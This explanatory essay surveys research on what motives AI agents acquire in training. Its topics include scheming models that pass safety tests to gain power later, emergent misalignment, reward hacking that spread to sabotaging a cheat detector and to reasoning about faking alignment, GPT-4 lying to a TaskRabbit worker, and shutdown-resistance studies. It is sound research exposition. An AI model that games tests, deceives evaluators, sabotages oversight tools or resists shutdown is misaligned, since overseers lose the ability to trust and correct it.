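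The last possibility is scheming, in which a model performs well in order to gain power later. Carlsmith lists three requirements: the model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about results beyond the period that training scores, and believe that scoring well will help it or other AI systems gain power. The third may be hard to meet, because training keeps adjusting a model even while it behaves well, so the goal it is trying to protect may change anyway. Scheming also takes extra reasoning, which could lower the model's score.

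An agent may have several kinds of goal at once. It might weigh them against each other, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity, or it might switch between them. Kokotajlo compares the second kind of agent to a company that follows its humanitarian mission when it is obvious what the mission requires and otherwise maximises profit. Such an agent could obey its written rules whenever they clearly apply and pursue a high score the rest of the time.

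Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, each estimated how likely each kind of goal was to be prominent in Agent-3's behaviour. Their estimates can add up to more than 100% because several kinds of goal can be prominent at once.

| Kind of goal | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developers wrote down | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
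| A distorted version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward or high scores | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Proxies, including useful means valued for their own sake | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Different goals in different situations | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Several goals weighed against each other | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Three people who worked on the AI 2027 scenario differed by a factor of ten in how likely they thought the agent was to want reward. Their estimates were closest for goals that vary with the situation. They had to choose a specific outcome for the story, so they had the AI systems come to value useful means for their own sake. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

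### Why good behaviour reveals so little

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program and scores the result with accurate tests. The company would see the same repair from agents with very different motives. A conscientious agent would fix the program because the user needs it to work, and an agent that wants high scores would fix it for the score. An agent with a proxy goal, such as making error messages disappear, would fix it to get rid of the messages, and a schemer would fix it to keep people's trust.

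Developers can tell these agents apart only in situations where the agents' motives lead to different actions. In one such situation, which Carlsmith calls an honest test, developers truthfully tell a model that it will get a high reward for doing something it should not do.

| What the agent wants | Routine task with accurate scoring | Honest offer of reward for breaking a rule | Unfamiliar situation without scoring |
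|---|---|---|---|
| To act as a conscientious character would | Does the task | Refuses | Does what the character plausibly would |
| High scores | Does the task | Breaks the rule | Hard to predict; it may act as if someone were still scoring it |
| Proxies | Does the task | Depends on the proxies | Pursues the proxies, even if the task suffers |
| Power later, for some further goal | Does the task | Does whatever best protects its prospects | Behaves well until it has a good chance to gain power |

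An honest test can expose an agent that wants high scores, but an agent that refuses to break the rule could be either conscientious or scheming. A schemer might also break the rule if it thought developers would retrain it for refusing.

Passing a safety test may be only weak evidence that a model is honest. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a model is a schemer, that a schemer passes a test 95% of the time, and that an honest model passes it 99% of the time. After one pass, the chance that the model is a schemer falls only to about 24.2%. After a hundred passes on independent tests, it falls to about 0.5%. It falls only because a schemer fails slightly more often than an honest model. If a schemer recognises tests well enough to pass 99% of them, the chance stays at 25% however many tests the model passes.

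Failures can be more informative, because they sometimes happen when different motives would lead to different actions. Much of the best evidence about language models' motives therefore comes from experiments in which researchers trained a model to do one bad thing and looked at what else changed.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some of the misaligned answers favoured AI ruling over humans.

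One comparison model was trained on secure code and remained well behaved. Another was trained on insecure code that users had requested for a computer security class, and it did not become broadly misaligned either. The broad misalignment therefore depended on both the insecure code and what writing it implied about the writer.

Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would give each answer. Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-thousand probability that the Assistant is malicious. A well-meaning programmer leaves a serious security hole in one program in a hundred, while a malicious one does so in half. Each insecure program then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability rises to about 5% after one program, 71% after two and 99% after three. If the user asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would write it, so the probability would not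 change. The example shows why the request matters, although a real network keeps no explicit list of possible characters and learns in much smaller steps.

The same reasoning applies to harmless traits. Training a model to use archaic bird names made it more likely to answer as if it were the 19th century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states.

Marks and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they called a "toxic persona". The pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active after training that caused emergent misalignment. The model misbehaved more when the researchers strengthened the pattern and less when they weakened it. The training had apparently brought out a kind of character the model had already learned.

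According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), later researchers produced emergent misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. An adapter that changed the weights in only one direction was enough. Unlike models that users had tricked into ignoring their safety training, these models could still refuse harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

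However, Betley and colleagues' main model still gave acceptable answers to most of the selected questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage was broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after the narrow training from its internal activity on that question beforehand. These results fit the idea that fine-tuning builds on existing tendencies, but they are weak evidence that the model acquired a single new goal.

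### When cheating in training spreads

Betley and colleagues deliberately chose bad training examples. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning could have the same effect. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to such cheating.

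When the model learned to cheat, its scores on several unrelated measures of misalignment rose sharply. It showed two behaviours that nobody had rewarded. When researchers asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. About half of its responses to simple questions about its goals contained reasoning about appearing more aligned than it was.

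An agent that wanted high scores might sabotage a tool for catching cheats, so that result alone would fit the reward hypothesis. But the model also became more willing to cooperate with malicious people, which did not raise its score. The persona hypothesis explains this more easily, because someone who cheats at work is more likely to be dishonest in other ways.

The researchers then changed only the instructions, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, a method called inoculation prompting. The model cheated as often as before, but its misalignment on the other measures fell by 75% to 90%. Most of that misalignment therefore depended on the context in which the model cheated, which is hard to explain if the rewarded actions alone determine what a model comes to want. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school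 play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat, did not rise in runs where they never learned to cheat, and stayed about as low with inoculation prompts. The study also tried to produce the same protection by training a model on documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this belief under direct questioning, in debates and when judging its own cheating, but the belief did not protect it from emergent misalignment.

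This fits poorly with the simplest version of the persona hypothesis. Documents about the Assistant can change what it does. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German" replied in German when told to act as Pangolin, though its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. But a model's sincere-sounding opinion about cheating may have little connection with the parts of the network that determine how cheating affects its character.

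### Measuring preferences directly

Researchers can also ask models what they prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and had each choose by answering only "A" or "B". They asked each question several times in both orders, because answers can vary with the order and between attempts.

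They then gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ² that best fitted the model's choices. The chance that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If x is worth 1 more than y and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts choices the researchers held back, the more the model behaves as if it had one consistent ranking.

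More capable models fitted the formula better, and their preferences contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models had cycles in fewer than 1%. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

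Larger models also seemed to value some outcomes as means to others. The researchers described situations that could lead to good or bad results with certain probabilities, and the value a model gave each situation roughly matched the value it gave the likely results. This match disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic, so the preferences evidently drew on knowledge of how the world works.

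As models became more capable, they ranked outcomes more similarly to one another. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. Developers also train their models to behave in similar ways, which could have the same effect. Both explanations could be true even if intelligence does not itself lead to any particular values.

Some of the shared preferences were reassuring, such as a dislike of outcomes in which AI gained power by coercion, which grew stronger in larger models. Others were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's. It might deny preferring one country's people to another's if someone asked it outright.

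Such a denial could mean the model was hiding its real values, or that the two questions led it to produce two unrelated kinds of text. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) somewhat supports the second explanation. It found that leading models' apparent cultural values varied greatly with question format, so small choices by researchers could change the result.

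Asking in both orders does not fully solve this problem. If a model always answers "A", it will choose each outcome half the time, and the formula will count it as indifferent between them, even though it may not have compared them at all. Consistency is stronger evidence of preferences, since a model that answered at random could not produce a stable ranking of 500 outcomes. But a model that predicted how a typical writer would rank the outcomes might also produce a stable ranking without caring about any of them.

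Marks and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences without asking about them. They gave it the beginning of a user's message, which offered a simple probability problem if a coin landed heads and a request to help poison a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it usually favoured the side that led to the task it preferred, while the version without later training gave both sides about equal chances.

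The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences affected text outside the Assistant's own lines. This suggests the preferences are more than a way of talking, but it does not show how hard the model would work to satisfy them, which matters more for an agent that can act in the world.

### The criticism of motive-reading

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Researchers collected such stories without working out how often impressive combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unknowingly prompting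 him. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in studies of AI. GPT-4 famously hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it, and lied about being blind to persuade the worker to help. It is less well known that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

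They also object to weak comparisons. In a study of whether models cheat at chess, one definition of cheating included unexpected moves because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, but it might also have been playing badly. Many studies of shutdown give a model two conflicting instructions, such as finishing a set of problems and switching itself off, then treat any failure to switch off as resistance. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, but that would not worry anyone.

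Summerfield and colleagues' last criticism concerns the language researchers use to describe models. Models can often distinguish test conversations from others, and researchers have described this as the models knowing that they are being tested. Summerfield and colleagues reply that an image classifier can distinguish indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They compare a language model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster does not reveal what the actor wants or how they will behave off stage.

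A model's confession can also mislead, because the model may be playing a role. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that any part of its training rewarded this goal. Making paperclips is the standard goal of a dangerous AI in stories and thought experiments, and the model was apparently playing that role.

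Even detailed records of a real incident can support different conclusions about what the agents wanted. OpenAI reported that the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August 2026, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents had mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Both motives concern doing well on the test, but an agent that wants to understand its scorer will look for different things from one that wants the answers. METR has urged companies to log such incidents and to investigate how the motives behind the worst ones arose in training.

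Summerfield and colleagues ask for better evidence about scheming, but they don't claim that future models are unlikely to scheme. Some studies provide better evidence of this kind. Betley and colleagues compared training on insecure code with training on the same kind of code when users had requested it. The studies of reward hacking compared models that cheated with ones that did not, and cheating that broke the rules with cheating that the instructions allowed. These comparisons rule out some simple explanations, such as that the model was only following instructions in the test, but they can't establish a model's ultimate goals.

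Marks and colleagues also offer a partial answer to the actor comparison. They accept that it may be wrong to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but think it is reasonable to attribute them to the character. We can say that Hamlet wants revenge, and use this to predict what he will do next, without saying that the actor wants it. A deployed model plays nearly the same role in millions of conversations, so researchers can test whether the character's supposed values predict its behaviour in new conversations. The prediction will fail if the model takes on a different role.

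### From early agents to later ones

Even a correct account of today's agents might not apply to their successors, because more capable agents may change their values by thinking about them. Kokotajlo gives the example of two friends with similar values who disagree strongly about strange thought experiments in a philosophy class. Their answers may depend on how the teacher words the question or on a film they saw the day before. Similarly, an agent may have consistent goals in ordinary situations but no settled way of extending them to very unfamiliar ones. If later agents reason for much longer, or face choices no agent has faced before, small differences between their values could grow.

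Mazeika and colleagues found one sign that capable models might resist changes to their values. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these futures more when the reversal affected a strong preference. But an agent may not resist a change it reaches through reflection, because it accepts the reasons for it. Similarly, people who would refuse a drug that altered their morals may still let an argument change them.

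Another difficulty is that training may shift from imitation toward reinforcement. Networks have mastered chess and Go by playing only against themselves, with no human games to copy, so any goals they have cannot come from a human character. As developers spend more on reinforcement learning, language models might acquire more goals and ways of thinking that have no counterpart in human text.

The evidence on how much later training adds is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which models struggled to learn new kinds of encryption that were rare in their pretraining data, and another in which small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. They also report an informal impression, from people who work closely with AI models, that the persona model became no worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, although developers greatly expanded later training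 that year. They expect the persona model to be least reliable for agents that do very unfamiliar work, such as running hundreds of factories from sensor data.

Developers also correct the failures they can see, which makes each generation's test results look better than its overall behaviour. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, and tests can reveal half of them. If developers remove 90% of the visible ones, 5 visible and 50 hidden tendencies remain. The number of visible tendencies falls by 90%, but the total falls by only 45%, and 91% of those remaining are hidden.

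In Anthropic's study of reward hacking, ordinary safety training on conversations made the cheating model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in tasks where it acted as an agent. Anyone who tested it only by chatting would have thought the training had worked. More varied safety training worked better, so part of the solution is to train and test models in a wider range of situations.

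Corrections made early in training might be more reliable than later ones. Carlsmith points out that before a model understands it is in training, it has no reason to hide a goal that conflicts with its reward, so training will tend to weaken that goal whenever the goal lowers the model's score.

There are also good reasons to expect some continuity. Training tends to reuse abilities a network already has, which Marks and colleagues compare to evolution turning the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. A model that can already simulate many kinds of agent can easily become one, so later training will often adjust an existing character instead of building a new source of goals. This should also apply to more capable models as long as developers start from human text, though less strongly if they train the models for much longer afterwards.

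Later models also learn from text about earlier ones. In a 2026 study described by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues added more descriptions of AI behaviour to the pretraining data. Descriptions of bad behaviour made the finished assistant behave worse, and descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. Anthropic has trained models on stories about admirable AI systems for this reason. The same effect could pass on faults, because a model trained on many accounts of AI systems cheating on tests may learn that cheating is what AI systems do.
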